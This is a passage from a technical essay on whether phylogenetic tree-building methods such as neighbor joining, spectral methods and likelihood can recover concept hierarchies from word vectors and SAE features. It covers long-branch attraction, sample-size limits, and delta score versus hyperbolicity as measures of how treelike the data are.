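| Three further patterns of depth or of plants against animals | 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06 |

The two finer contrasts have the same value, so real data can show any mixture of them. The next value, 1.73, is close enough for moderate noise to mix it in as well. The theorem extends to trees with more than two branches per junction if all junctions at the same depth have the same number of branches. For irregular trees, which include most of WordNet, it holds only approximately.

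To test the prediction, the team kept 11,735 word senses, each with an unambiguous word that is a single token in Gemma 2B. From these they sampled symmetrical trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each of 21 top-level words. They measured how much the leading directions of the actual vectors overlapped with those predicted from the tree. For both word2vec and Gemma's output vectors, the overlap was clearly higher than after shuffling words across the whole vocabulary, and also higher than in a stricter baseline that shuffled words only within each tree. With trees of seven words, 144 top-level words qualified, and the overlap exceeded the stricter baseline for most of them.

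The word2vec result is less independent than it may seem, because Nava and Wyart computed those vectors directly from the co-occurrence table instead of training them. The Gemma result does extend the finding to another kind of representation. Nava and Wyart also tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using single words as prompts, and found an overlap that was above the baselines but much weaker. This case is more relevant to most concept hierarchies, because researchers usually train SAEs on internal activations. Testing only one layer, with no sentence around each word, may have understated the effect.

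Nava and Wyart conclude that word statistics alone could produce this geometry. The same fitted decline also reproduces a pattern that Park and colleagues had explained by its function, in which the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's. But the test only checks whether the vectors agree with WordNet. It doesn't reconstruct the tree from the vectors, which is harder because many other trees might agree with them almost as well.

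### How quickly the signal fades

The fitted decline for a distance of *d* steps is

*f*(*d*) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*)

Taking the negative logarithm gives −ln *f*(*d*) = 1.235*d* − 0.677. The first term is a tree distance in which each step has length 1.235. The constant shortens every distance between leaves by the same amount. Each of the three ways of pairing four leaves adds two distances, so all three sums fall by 1.353. This changes neither the inferred pairing nor the length of the inner branch. Dividing the similarities by 1.967 before taking the logarithm would remove the constant.

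The difficulty is the size of the similarities themselves:

| Steps apart | Average similarity | Equivalent excess over chance co-occurrence | Distance after the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 80% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 18% | 1.79 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 5% | 3.03 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.4% | 4.26 |
| 6 | 0.0012 | 0.12% | 6.73 |

In a symmetrical tree with three levels below the top, leaves on opposite sides of the root are six steps apart. If two such words would co-occur 1,000 times by chance, the count would vary randomly by about 3%, assuming that co-occurrences are independent. This variation is more than 25 times the expected excess, and the two would be equal only at about 700,000 co-occurrences. Many distant pairs will also co-occur slightly less often than expected by chance, which makes the similarity negative and its logarithm undefined.

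These figures are averages, but a tree-building method has to work with individual pairs of concepts. Robins and worms, for example, may appear together far more often than their positions in WordNet suggest. A larger corpus would not remove such discrepancies, because they are not counting errors.

The logarithm is also only correct if similarity declines exponentially with distance. Nava and Wyart's averages support this for word counts, but their comparison with the vectors also scored above the baselines with a slower decline, *f*(*d*) = 1.967 × (1 + *d*)^(−2.153). If similarities followed that curve, taking logarithms for the robin, penguin, salmon and seahorse would give a sum of 7.03 for the correct pairing and 6.98 for the one that puts robin with salmon. The wrong pairing would have the smaller sum and win, even with perfect data. Inverting the true curve would recover the distances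 whatever its shape, so it would be worth measuring how similarity declines in the model's own vectors before choosing a transformation.

### Neighbor joining

Real distances rarely satisfy the four-point condition exactly, so biologists need methods that tolerate errors. Neighbor joining is one of the most widely used. As Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter, in *Why Neighbor-Joining Works*, describe it, the method calculates a score for every pair of the *n* leaves:

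*Q*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*i*, *j*) − (*R*ᵢ + *R*ⱼ) ÷ (*n* − 2)

where *R*ᵢ is the sum of the distances from leaf *i* to all the others. It joins the pair with the lowest score and replaces it with a single new leaf, whose distance to each remaining leaf is the average of the two old distances. It then recalculates the scores and repeats the process until three leaves remain.

Subtracting *R* corrects for leaves that are far from all the others. For robin, *R* is 6 + 3 + 7 = 16, and for penguin it is 6 + 7 + 11 = 24. The score for robin and penguin is 6 − 40/2 = −14, while the score for robin and salmon is 3 − 32/2 = −13. Neighbor joining picks the pair with the lower score, robin and penguin, which is correct even though they are twice as far apart as robin and salmon.

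With four leaves, neighbor joining always chooses the pairing with the smallest sum. With more leaves, Mihaescu and colleagues show that its score for a pair of leaves is equivalent to an average over all the sets of four that contain the pair, so it can find the right tree even if a few sets are misleading. In their five-leaf example, it does so although one set of four favours the wrong pairing. But averaging can also lead to the wrong tree. With up to seven leaves, neighbor joining always finds the right tree if every set of four favours the correct pairing, but Mihaescu and colleagues give an eight-leaf example in which it fails despite this.

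Under the shifting lemma, which comes from earlier work, adding a constant to all the distances from one leaf doesn't change the shape of the resulting tree. The constant 0.677 in the logarithm of the fitted decline therefore doesn't affect the shape either. Nor does unusual noise in a concept's vector, if it weakens the concept's similarity to every other concept by the same factor.

### How much error neighbor joining tolerates

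The standard guarantee comes from *The Performance of Neighbor-Joining Methods of Phylogenetic Reconstruction* (Atteson, 1999). Neighbor joining returns the correct tree if every estimated distance differs from its true value by less than half the length of the shortest inner branch. The four animals, whose inner branch has length 1, show why the limit is one half. If the distances within the two true pairs are 0.5 too long and the other four are 0.5 too short, all three sums equal 13 and no longer identify the correct pairing. Erdős and colleagues generalize this argument by showing that for any tree, there is a different tree whose distances differ from the first tree's by barely more than half the shortest inner branch. No method that is right on exact tree distances can therefore guarantee the correct tree under larger errors.

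For the fitted decline, the shortest possible inner branch is one step, or 1.235, so each distance may be wrong by up to half of that, 0.62. Each similarity must therefore be within a factor of 1.85 of its true value. This allows values from 0.09 to 0.31 at two steps and from 0.0006 to 0.0022 at six steps.

Atteson's condition doesn't require the errors to be random or independent, which makes it easier to apply to concepts than most results in phylogenetics. But it assumes that the true distances fit a tree in which every junction has three branches and no inner branch is very short. Near-duplicate features would create tiny inner branches. A parent with a dozen equally related children amounts to a series of inner branches of length zero, so no error is small enough to meet the condition.

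A second guarantee, which Atteson conjectured and Mihaescu and colleagues proved, applies to individual branches. Neighbor joining recovers a split if all errors in the distances are below a quarter of the length of the split's branch, however short the other branches are. It still recovers the split if distances between leaves on the same side are far too short. The proof allows junctions with many children. A clear division between animals and tools could therefore be reliable even in a tree whose finer groupings are arbitrary.

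We don't know the true distances, so we can't confirm that either condition holds, but we can sometimes show that Atteson's fails. According to Erdős and colleagues, if the two largest sums for some set of four concepts differ by *P*, then every tree must have at least one distance that is off by *P*/4 or more. If *P* is 4, for example, at least one distance is off by 1 or more, and Atteson's guarantee applies only if every inner branch of the true tree is longer than 2. Mihaescu and colleagues note that neighbor joining often finds the correct tree even when the condition fails.

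### How much data is enough

Getting errors this small takes enough samples, and *A Few Logs Suffice to Build (Almost) All Trees (I)* (Erdős, Steel and colleagues, 1999) establishes a minimum for any method by counting. With *k* binary samples for each of *n* leaves, there are 2^(*nk*) possible datasets, and a method that is right more than half of the time on every tree needs at least as many possible datasets as there are trees. This requires at least 7 samples per leaf for 100 leaves and at least 13 for 10,000 leaves, because the minimum grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Keeping the largest set of compatible traits, an option mentioned earlier for features that conflict, needs far more samples per leaf, with the number growing at least as fast as *n* log *n*.

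For neighbor joining, Warnow, Moret and St. John, in *Absolute Convergence*, give a number of samples that is sufficient. It is proportional to

log *n* × e^(*O*(*g* × diameter))

where *g* is the length of the longest branch and the diameter is the number of branches on the longest path between two leaves. The exponential comes from the faded similarities of distant pairs. A correlation near zero has a sampling error of about 1/√*k*. At the fitted rate of decline, the correlation over three steps is 0.025, and the sampling error is equally large at about 1,650 samples. Over six steps, the correlation is 0.0006, and it takes about 2.7 million samples to get the error down to that size.

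A biologist can sometimes reduce sampling error by sequencing more DNA, but a word vector has a fixed length. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, which would give a sampling error of 0.022 if each coordinate were an independent sample. If similarity between the vectors declined at the fitted rate, pairs more than three steps apart would be practically indistinguishable from unrelated pairs. SAE feature activations don't have this limit because researchers can run the model on more text.

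The method that Erdős and colleagues propose in their first paper avoids the distant pairs by using sets of four leaves close to the branch in question, and then infers the rest of the tree from these. The number of samples it needs depends on the tree's depth, which they define by the number of steps from an inner branch to the nearest leaf on each side. Depth grows only as log log *n* in almost all random trees, so a number of samples that grows as a power of log *n* is enough for these trees, provided that the flip probability on every branch lies between fixed limits. The diameter grows much faster, at least in proportion to √*n* under one common model of random trees and to log *n* under another.

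Concept hierarchies should suit this approach particularly well, because words such as "bird" and "animal" have vectors of their own. We can treat such a word as a leaf on an outer branch of length zero. To test the branch between bird and animal, we could then use robin, bird, animal and fish:

| Pairing | Steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| robin–bird, animal–fish | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| robin–animal, bird–fish | 2 + 2 | 4 |
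| robin–fish, bird–animal | 3 + 1 | 4 |

No pair is more than three steps apart, so the weakest average similarity is 0.048 instead of 0.014 or 0.0012. The same approach works for branches near the root of a large tree. Nobody appears to have tried this on a language model, and it would depend on the vector for "bird" lying between those for "robin" and "animal". If "bird" is represented mostly as another kind of animal word, its outer branch will be long and the approach will lose much of its advantage.

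Checking many sets of four is also slow. For *n* concepts, the running time of the first method grows roughly as *n*⁵, which is impractical when there are thousands. The second paper by Erdős and colleagues introduces a faster method that needs somewhat more data.

### Spectral neighbor joining

Jaffe and colleagues avoid taking logarithms of tiny similarities by working with the similarities directly. If a single branch separates a group of leaves from the rest, every path out of the group crosses that branch. The table of similarities between the group and the rest then has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of each other. With a correlation of 0.8 per unit of length, the rows for the correct pair of birds are:

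| | salmon | seahorse |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.512 | 0.210 |
| penguin | 0.210 | 0.086 |

Each number in the first row is 2.44 times the one below it. If we wrongly group robin with salmon, the rows are 0.262 and 0.210 for robin's similarities to penguin and seahorse, and 0.210 and 0.262 for salmon's. These rows are not multiples of each other. The table's second singular value measures how far it is from rank one, and is zero for the correct pair and 0.052 for the wrong one. Spectral neighbor joining starts with every leaf in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combined table has the smallest second singular value.

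The method is consistent, and its guarantee can be much better than the one for neighbor joining. If the similarity *δ* across every branch is above about 0.71 (*δ*² > 1/2), the error the method tolerates doesn't depend on the size of the tree. The number of samples that Jaffe and colleagues prove sufficient then grows roughly as the square of the number of leaves. Below 0.71, the tolerance shrinks as the tree grows.

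The fitted similarity per step is only 0.29, well below this threshold. If every branch had that value, the tolerance for the table's combined error would be 0.0019 for 8 leaves and about 0.00001 for 64. Doubling the number of concepts would multiply the sufficient number of samples by about 140, compared with 4 in the favourable case. These are worst-case guarantees, and the method may need far less data in practice.

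In simulations with 512 leaves, spectral neighbor joining was considerably more accurate than ordinary neighbor joining on trees whose leaves branch off one at a time, but its advantage was smaller on symmetrical trees. Both methods also beat the recursive grouping method of Choi and colleagues on symmetrical trees with 128 leaves. These comparisons used similarities of 0.85 or 0.9 across branches, so the results are weak evidence about trees with links as weak as those Nava and Wyart measured. Simulating trees with a similarity of 0.29 per step would be an easy way to find out which method suits concepts better.

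### Samples that are neither independent nor alike

The results on sample size assume independent samples, but words from the same document aren't independent. Neither are the coordinates of a vector. Whitening, which Nava and Wyart applied to Gemma's output vectors, removes correlations between coordinates across the vocabulary, but not more complicated forms of dependence.

They also require every sample to come from the same process on the same tree. In biology, some DNA sites change faster than others, and Erdős and colleagues point out that the data may not determine the tree at all if the distribution of these rates is unknown. Language models probably have a similar problem, because two concepts can be closely related in recipes and almost unrelated in legal documents.

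Suppose the four animals have a correlation of 0.95 per unit of length on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the other half. The tree is the same in both halves, and either half alone would give the correct pairing. If we pool the inputs, the correlations are 0.391 within each true pair, 0.537 for robin and salmon, and 0.286 for penguin and seahorse. The negative logarithms sum to 1.879 for the correct pairing and 1.873 for the pairing of robin with salmon. The smaller sum determines the choice, so we would pick the wrong pairing, and more inputs of the same kind would not change that. Building separate trees for different kinds of text and comparing them would be a simple check for this problem.

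## When more data gives the wrong tree

A method can also converge on a wrong tree even when every sample comes from the same process on the same tree. Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, proved this for parsimony, which picks the tree that needs the fewest trait changes. In his four-species example, the true tree pairs each of two fast-changing species with a slow-changing one. As the number of traits grows, the probability that parsimony groups the two fast-changing species together approaches 1.

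### Two concepts on long branches

The same could happen to concepts. Suppose a model's true tree pairs kakapo (a flightless parrot) with robin, and wobbegong (a carpet shark) with salmon, giving the quartet ab|cd with the concepts in that order. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.3 along the kakapo and wobbegong branches, and 0.9 along the robin branch, the salmon branch and the inner branch between the two pairs. With two-state traits, a correlation of *r* means a flip probability of (1 − *r*)/2, so each trait flips with probability 0.35 on each of the two long branches and 0.05 on each of the three short ones.

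The clearest evidence for the true pairing is a trait that flips on the inner branch and nowhere else, which happens in 1.9% of traits. But in 0.35² × 0.95³ = 10.5% of traits, kakapo and wobbegong both flip and nothing else does. Parsimony can explain such a trait with one change instead of two by putting kakapo and wobbegong together. Counting every combination of flips gives these totals:

| Pairing | Share of traits | Sum of raw correlations | Sum of distances (−ln *r*) |
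|---|---|---|---|
| kakapo–robin, wobbegong–salmon (true) | 4.0% | 0.54 | 2.62 |
| kakapo–wobbegong, robin–salmon | 10.7% | 0.81 | 2.83 |
| kakapo–salmon, robin–wobbegong | 2.6% | 0.49 | 2.83 |

Parsimony picks the pairing that the most traits support, so it groups kakapo with wobbegong. With 20 traits, there is still a 13% chance that more of them support the true pairing than this false one. The chance falls to 3% with 100 traits and to less than one in ten million with 1,000. Resampling the traits would not reveal the error, because the resampled data would have the same bias.

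Su and Townsend (2015), in *Utility of characters evolving at diverse rates of evolution*, measure this by subtracting the largest share for a false pairing from the share for the true one. The result here is −6.7 percentage points, and a negative value means that adding more traits of the same kind will lead parsimony to the wrong tree. They also separate real support for the true pairing from coincidental support. In this quartet, only the 1.9% is real, so about half of the true pairing's 4.0% share is also coincidence.

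Parsimony fails under Felsenstein's condition, *P*² > *Q*(1 − *Q*), where *P* is the flip probability on the two long branches and *Q* is the probability on the other three. This example meets the condition, since *P*² is 0.1225 and *Q*(1 − *Q*) is 0.0475. Adding up raw correlations fails under the same condition, because in this model the share of traits supporting a pairing increases with the pairing's correlation sum. When the correlation on the short branches is 0.9, both methods fail once the correlation on the long branches drops below 0.56.

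Keeping the largest set of compatible traits can also converge on a wrong tree, as Felsenstein showed with a rooted example of three species. Traits that change more slowly do help. If every flip probability in the quartet were ten times smaller, *P*² would be 0.0012, less than the 0.0050 for *Q*(1 − *Q*), and parsimony would find the true tree.

The name long-branch attraction is slightly misleading, because kakapo and wobbegong are the least similar of the six pairs, with a correlation of 0.081. Pairing robin and salmon, which have a correlation of 0.729, leaves kakapo and wobbegong as the other pair. Philippe, Zhou and colleagues (2005) note in *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics* that "short-branch attraction" would be an equally good name. A sensible-looking pair of common, typical concepts may therefore be as doubtful as an odd pair of rare ones.

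### Logarithms and average linkage

If we take logarithms first, the true pairing has the smallest sum, so neighbor joining would choose it. The logarithm removes the bias but not the sampling error. With 2,048 independent samples, the correlation of 0.081 has an error of about 0.022, which shifts its logarithm by about 0.27. The gap between the sums is only 0.21, so the choice would still be unreliable, but with logarithms, more samples would make it more reliable.

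Raw similarity can also produce a grouping where none exists. If the inner branch had length zero, the four concepts would form a star. The raw correlations would still sum to 0.90 for the pairing of robin with salmon and 0.54 for each of the other two pairings. The distance sums would all be 2.62, correctly showing no grouping. Concept hierarchies contain many such flat groups.

Average-linkage clustering, which biologists call UPGMA, gets the quartet wrong even with exact distances. It first joins the closest pair, robin and salmon, which are 0.32 apart. Kakapo and wobbegong are each 1.36 from that pair on average and 2.51 from each other, so the method adds them to the pair one at a time, producing a chain with no group for birds or for fish.

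UPGMA assumes that the tree is ultrametric, with every leaf equally far from the root. On such a tree, the closest two leaves are always siblings. Living species would fit this assumption if they all changed at the same constant rate, but there is no comparable reason for concepts to fit it. With the root in the middle of the inner branch, kakapo is 1.26 from the root and robin is 0.16. The assumption can be checked on any three leaves, since the two largest distances between them must be equal. For kakapo, robin and wobbegong, the two largest are 2.51 and 1.41.

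Maximum likelihood resists long-branch attraction because it allows for the chance that a trait flipped separately on two long branches, so it doesn't treat every shared state as evidence of a shared branch. Felsenstein argued that, with enough data, the method converges on the correct tree if its model of how traits change is correct.

### When likelihood fails

With the wrong model, likelihood, like parsimony, can do worse as data are added. In *Phylogenomic mixture models outperform homogeneous and partitioned models*, Pisani, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) simulated proteins in which different sites favoured different amino acids. They used a ten-species tree with the same arrangement of long and short branches as Felsenstein's. When the long branches were five times their original length, a likelihood model that ignored the differences between sites found the true tree in 2% of datasets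 with 7,743 sites and in none with 30,942. A Bayesian model called CAT-GTR, which sorts sites into classes with their own amino acid frequencies, found it in 66% of the smaller datasets and 98% of the larger ones.

The simple model looked much better on a tree whose long branches really did belong together, which it recovered every time. But it greatly overestimated the length of the branch that united them because it counted coincidences as shared history, and its success was partly due to this error.

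Szánthó, Lartillot and colleagues (2023) explain in *Compositionally Constrained Sites Drive Long-Branch Attraction* that if a site accepts only two amino acids, two unrelated species will often match there by chance. They measure how restricted a site is by its effective number of amino acids, 1/Σπ², where π is the frequency of each amino acid at the site. A model that treats all sites as average underestimates how often chance matches occur at the most restricted sites, so it counts them as evidence that the species are related. In simulations with short branches of length 0.1, such models chose the wrong tree once the long branches reached 0.8. In real data, they also misplaced nematodes, flatworms and the parasites called Microsporidia.

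SAE features could cause a stronger version of this problem. By the same formula, a feature that is active for 1% of concepts has an effective number of states of only 1.02. Suppose half the features are active for 50% of concepts and the other half for 1%. If a researcher pools them and computes one correlation for each pair of concepts, two unrelated concepts will have a correlation of about 0.32, because both lack nearly all the rare features. If the quartet's correlations hold within each half, the pooled distances sum to 1.38 for the true pairing and 1.20 for pairing kakapo with wobbegong. Taking the logarithm no longer helps, and neither does adding more features. Subtracting each feature's average over all concepts before computing the correlations would fix the problem.

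Likelihood can also fail when branch lengths differ between parts of the data, as they might between recipes and legal documents. Philippe and colleagues simulated DNA in two halves with different branch lengths, on trees whose long branches were 4.5 times the short ones on average. They recorded how long the inner branch had to be for each method to find the true tree half the time:

| Difference in each outer branch between halves | Likelihood | Parsimony |
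|---|---|---|
| none | about 0 | 0.126 |
| 3-fold | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| 19-fold | 0.196 | 0.188 |

Likelihood lost its advantage over parsimony only at the most extreme setting. Philippe and colleagues estimated that the average difference in real proteins is equivalent to about 1.4-fold, and they recommend likelihood. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for concepts in different kinds of text.

Dividing the data in advance may not solve the problem. In another simulation by Pisani and colleagues, a model that treated five genes separately found the true tree in 38% of datasets. A simple likelihood model that didn't divide the data found it in 49%, and CAT-GTR found it in 96%. The important differences were between sites within each gene. Similarly, building separate trees for recipes and contracts would miss differences among the features or sentences within each type of document.

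Even the correct model can give the wrong tree when data are limited. Parks and Goldman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inference of Small Trees in the Presence of Long Branches*, simulated four DNA sequences of 1,000 sites, two of them on long branches. When those branches were extremely long, about 60% of the inferred trees wrongly joined them, and only about 13% were correct. More data corrects this error but reinforces the one that Felsenstein found, so rebuilding a tree with increasing amounts of data can help distinguish the two.

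Likelihood may also produce false groups within a star tree. Liu and colleagues show that when two of a star tree's four branches are short, likelihood favours joining those two. In a flat group of birds, the two most typical birds could therefore appear to form their own group.

### What might make a concept's branch long

Rare, noisy and idiosyncratic concepts are the most likely to have long branches, though this is inferred from the mathematics, not observed in models. A model may represent a rare word poorly because the word appeared in few contexts during training. An SAE feature may respond erratically to its concept, and Grandien and colleagues list features with no consistent concept among the typical failures of extracted hierarchies. A concept may also have many properties that its neighbours lack, as the kakapo does among birds.

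Noise is the easiest case to work out. Independent noise in a concept's vector multiplies its correlation with every other concept by the same factor:

√(signal variance ÷ total variance)

If the noise has eight times the variance of the signal, this factor is 1/3. A concept as typical as robin would then have a branch correlation of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, the same as kakapo's.

To test the idea, a researcher could estimate the length of each concept's outer branch from its distances to two others. For kakapo, with robin and wobbegong as the others, the estimate is

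(1.31 + 2.51 − 1.41) ÷ 2 = 1.20

The researcher could then check whether the estimates are larger for rarer words. Measuring each concept's vector twice, on separate sets of sentences, would show how much of the branch length comes from noise. If the two measurements of kakapo had a correlation of 1/9, noise alone would account for the factor of 1/3. Averaging over more sentences would shorten a branch that is long because of noise, but not one that is long because the concept is unusual.

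A more direct test would create long branches deliberately. The researcher could choose two common birds and two common fish that the method pairs correctly, then add independent noise to the vectors of one bird and one fish. If the inner branch is short enough, grouping by raw similarity should start to pair the two noisy concepts, while neighbor joining on the logarithms should not. If neighbor joining also wrongly paired naturally rare concepts, those concepts would probably share something besides noise.

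### Pools, angels and convergence

In biology, homoplasy is a resemblance that two species acquired separately. In Felsenstein's example it arises by chance, because a trait with only two states often ends up in the same state in both species. It can also have a systematic cause, as with the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately for flight.

The "pool" and "angel" groupings that Grandien and colleagues found in CLIP resemble this second kind. The word shared by swimming pools and billiards, and the wings shared by angels and birds, are like traits that arose separately.

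Taking logarithms doesn't protect against convergence of this kind. In the quartet, the tree accounts for a correlation of 0.081 between kakapo and wobbegong. Suppose articles about obscure animals often mention both, which raises the correlation. Once it exceeds 0.1, only about 0.02 more than the tree accounts for, pairing kakapo with wobbegong gives the smallest sum of distances. More articles of the same kind would make the wrong tree look more certain.

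If such a grouping accurately reflects CLIP, it is homoplasy only relative to a human taxonomy. A researcher could investigate its cause by checking how much of the evidence for the group comes from a single source. For angels, they could remove the features for wings and feathers, rebuild the tree and check whether angels move towards people or statues. For "pool", they could look for the same grouping in DINOv2, which was trained without text. If the grouping were absent there, that would support the idea that the word caused it.

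### Checking a suspicious group

One way biologists check whether long branches explain a group is to remove one of the suspect leaves and rebuild the tree. If kakapo caused wobbegong's wrong position, wobbegong should return to the fish once kakapo is gone. This requires a tree with more than four leaves. *A review of long-branch attraction* (Bergsten, 2005) recommends this check whenever biologists suspect the problem.

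However, *Analysis of long branch extraction and long branch shortening* (O'Connor, Sundberg and colleagues, 2010) found that an automated version of the check performed badly on simulated DNA from six species. The tests used 40,000 datasets for each of two trees. The check missed the error at the branch lengths where parsimony made it most reliably, and it raised false alarms on the tree whose long branches really belonged together. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that removing a species can create a new long branch. If removing kakapo left robin as the only bird, robin's branch would lengthen and could attract wobbegong in turn. Keeping several other birds in the tree should reduce this risk.

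Outgroups need a similar check, because a distant outgroup is usually a long branch itself. Bergsten describes how biologists once proposed that guinea pigs were not rodents because mice and rats were drawn towards the outgroup. If a researcher roots a tree of animals with "invoice", the animal with the noisiest vector may end up next to the root for the same reason. Building the tree with and without "invoice" would show whether including it rearranges the animals. The researcher could also replace "invoice" with random vectors. If it joins the tree where most of them do, it probably provides little information about the root, although the true root could still be there, since it can lie on the longest branch.

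Adding leaves can break up a long branch, and this should be easier for concepts than for species, because a species' intermediate forms may be extinct. Suppose parrot lies on the branch to kakapo and shark on the branch to wobbegong, each with a correlation of 0.7 to its group's junction. For parrot, robin, shark and salmon, the raw correlations sum to 1.26 for the correct pairing and 1.17 for parrot with shark and robin with salmon, so even raw similarity separates the birds from the fish. It would still fail on some sets of four that include both kakapo and wobbegong. Bergsten warns that badly chosen additions can create new problems, especially if they have long branches themselves.

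Comparing methods is quicker. If UPGMA or raw similarity groups two concepts and neighbor joining on the logarithms separates them, long branches are a plausible cause. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence because they can share a bias, as they do when a researcher pools common and rare features. Biologists test whether the branches are long enough to mislead a method by simulating data on a tree that keeps the two leaves apart and checking how often the method joins them. A high rate shows that the error is possible, but the two leaves may still be true relatives.

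A richer model can deal with the cause directly, as CAT-GTR did for proteins. Such a model need not add complexity that the data lack. Pisani and colleagues found that CAT-GTR usually used a single class on simulated data whose sites all had the same amino acid preferences. On the smaller datasets with varied preferences, it typically used about 87 classes. A comparable model for SAE features would give each feature its own base rate and rate of change.

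Szánthó and colleagues also check whether different kinds of sites favour the same tree, as they should, since all the sites have the same history. They sort sites by their effective number of amino acids and compare how well two rival trees explain each group. In one dataset, simple models produced a conflict over whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first from all other animals. Sites with up to about 10 to 12 effective amino acids supported comb jellies first, and the rest supported sponges first. A richer model based on CAT removed the conflict and supported sponges first, although the result was significant only when the outgroup consisted of the animals' closest relatives. A second dataset remained unresolved.

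The same check would be simple to run on concepts. A researcher would group features by how often they are active, then compare the support for each pairing across the groups. If only the rarest features placed kakapo with wobbegong, that pairing would probably be an artefact.

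## Measuring whether a tree fits at all

Removing suspicious leaves and comparing methods can lead to the right tree only if some tree fits the data. No tree fits months arranged in a circle, for instance. Two common scores measure how far a set of distances is from fitting any tree. Both are computed from the three sums in the four-point condition, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same vectors.

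### Two scores from the same three sums

For any four leaves, call the three sums *s*₁ ≤ *s*₂ ≤ *s*₃. On a tree the two largest are equal, so the gap *s*₃ − *s*₂ measures the misfit. The scores differ in what they divide it by:

hyperbolicity = ½(*s*₃ − *s*₂) ÷ largest distance in the data

delta score = (*s*₃ − *s*₂) ÷ (*s*₃ − *s*₁)

Hyperbolicity comes from the geometer Mikhail Gromov. In its original form, it is the largest half-gap among all sets of four points (Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues, *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity*, 2025). Researchers usually divide it by the largest distance, because otherwise doubling every vector would double the score. Some also double the result so that it runs from 0 to 1, as *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does. Others average over sets of four instead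 of taking the maximum, because the worst case may not represent the data as a whole (*Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings*, 2025).

The delta score comes from biology, where Holland and colleagues introduced it in 2002. It also runs from 0 to 1, and researchers average it over all sets of four. Three examples show how the scores behave:

| Four leaves | Sums | Hyperbolicity | Delta score |
|---|---|---|---|
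| Robin, penguin, salmon and seahorse, with the exact tree distances used earlier | 12, 14, 14 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with robin and seahorse 0.8 too far apart | 12, 14, 14.8 | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| January, April, July and October, evenly spaced on a circle | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0.29 | 1 |

The delta score compares the misfit with *s*₃ − *s*₁, which measures the evidence for a grouping because it is twice the length of the inner branch when the distances are exact. Hyperbolicity compares the misfit with the overall size of the distances, which include the outer branches. If all four outer branches in the second row were 10 units longer, hyperbolicity would fall from 0.036 to 0.013, while the delta score would stay at 0.29. Long branches therefore make the data look more treelike by hyperbolicity, even though they make a tree harder to infer.

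### Why random vectors look like a tree

High-dimensional vectors cause a worse problem. Take vectors with *N* independent random coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between two of them is

|*x*|² + |*y*|² − 2*x*·*y*

and averages 2*N*, so a typical distance is √(2*N*). For 2,048 coordinates that is 64. The distances vary around this value with a standard deviation of only about 1, however large *N* is, so in high dimensions all the vectors are almost equally far apart.

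Each of the three sums includes every vector once, so the |*x*|² terms affect all three equally and cancel when we subtract one sum from another. The dot products remain. They shift each sum by a random amount that is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of three such numbers exceeds the middle one by 0.85 on average, which gives

average hyperbolicity ≈ 0.42 ÷ √(2*N*)

This is 0.03 for 100 dimensions, 0.007 for 2,048 and 0.005 for 4,096. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions score about five times better than the animal tree with one slightly wrong distance. Taking the maximum doesn't help much, because among 100 random vectors of this size, the worst of the 3.9 million sets of four would score only about 0.045.

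The low score is correct in a narrow sense, because points at equal distances do fit a tree, but only a star tree.

The mean delta score stays near 0.5 for the same vectors. The random shifts are symmetrical, so the middle sum is as likely to be close to the largest as to the smallest, and the ratio averages one half whenever the dimension is high. If there is a real inner branch and each sum has a random error, the mean delta score falls to about 0.2 when the branch is 2.5 times as long as the error's standard deviation.

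Coordinates in a real model depend on each other and vary by different amounts. The formula still works for normally distributed vectors if we replace *N* with an effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the main directions. A model with 50 effective dimensions would then average 0.042 and one with 500 would average 0.013, even if neither had any hierarchy. This makes it risky to compare hyperbolicity between models. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026), for example, treats values near zero as evidence of strong tree structure in vision models, and finds slightly lower values in large models than in base ones. The large models' features have 1,536 dimensions, compared with 1,024 for the base models. With straight-line distances and no structure, that difference alone would lower the score by about 18%.

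The delta score is undefined when all three sums are equal, because the formula divides zero by zero. *Spatial Structure of Evolutionary Models of Dialects in Contact* (Murawaki, 2015) sets the score to 0 in this case. A perfect star therefore scores 0, like a perfect tree, but even slight noise raises its score to about 0.5. Such ties are rare with continuous vectors but common when distances are small counts of differences, so it is worth reporting how many sets of four are tied.

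### When a correct hierarchy scores badly

A delta score near 0.5 doesn't rule out a hierarchy, because concept hierarchies are often flat. Suppose the true tree has 15 groups of 15 concepts each, similar to the number of children per parent in the CLIP hierarchies. It contains about 104 million sets of four concepts. The tree specifies a pairing for only the 32% of sets in which exactly two concepts share a group, or the four form two pairs from two groups. The other 68% are stars, which have no pairing and average 0.5 with any noise. Even if every set with a pairing scored 0, the overall mean would be 0.34.

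A better test for such a hierarchy would use only the sets of four concepts for which it specifies a pairing. The researcher could compute the delta score on those sets and check how often the specified pairing has the smallest sum of within-pair distances. The distances should come from data that wasn't used to build the hierarchy, because the method that built it will already have selected for agreement with the data it used.

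The choice of distance can also hide a tree. Suppose each branch adds a vector perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the *squared* straight-line distance between two concepts then equals the sum of the squared lengths of the branches between them, so it is a tree distance. The plain distance is the square root of this, and generally isn't a tree distance. If we take square roots of the exact distances for robin, penguin, salmon and seahorse, the sums become 4.90, 5.05 and 5.29. The delta score rises from 0 to 0.62, which is worse than the score for random vectors. It would have stayed at 0 with equal branches, so the increase comes from combining square roots with unequal branches. Nava and Wyart's theory of word statistics predicts near-perpendicular steps, so researchers should try squared distances as well as plain ones.

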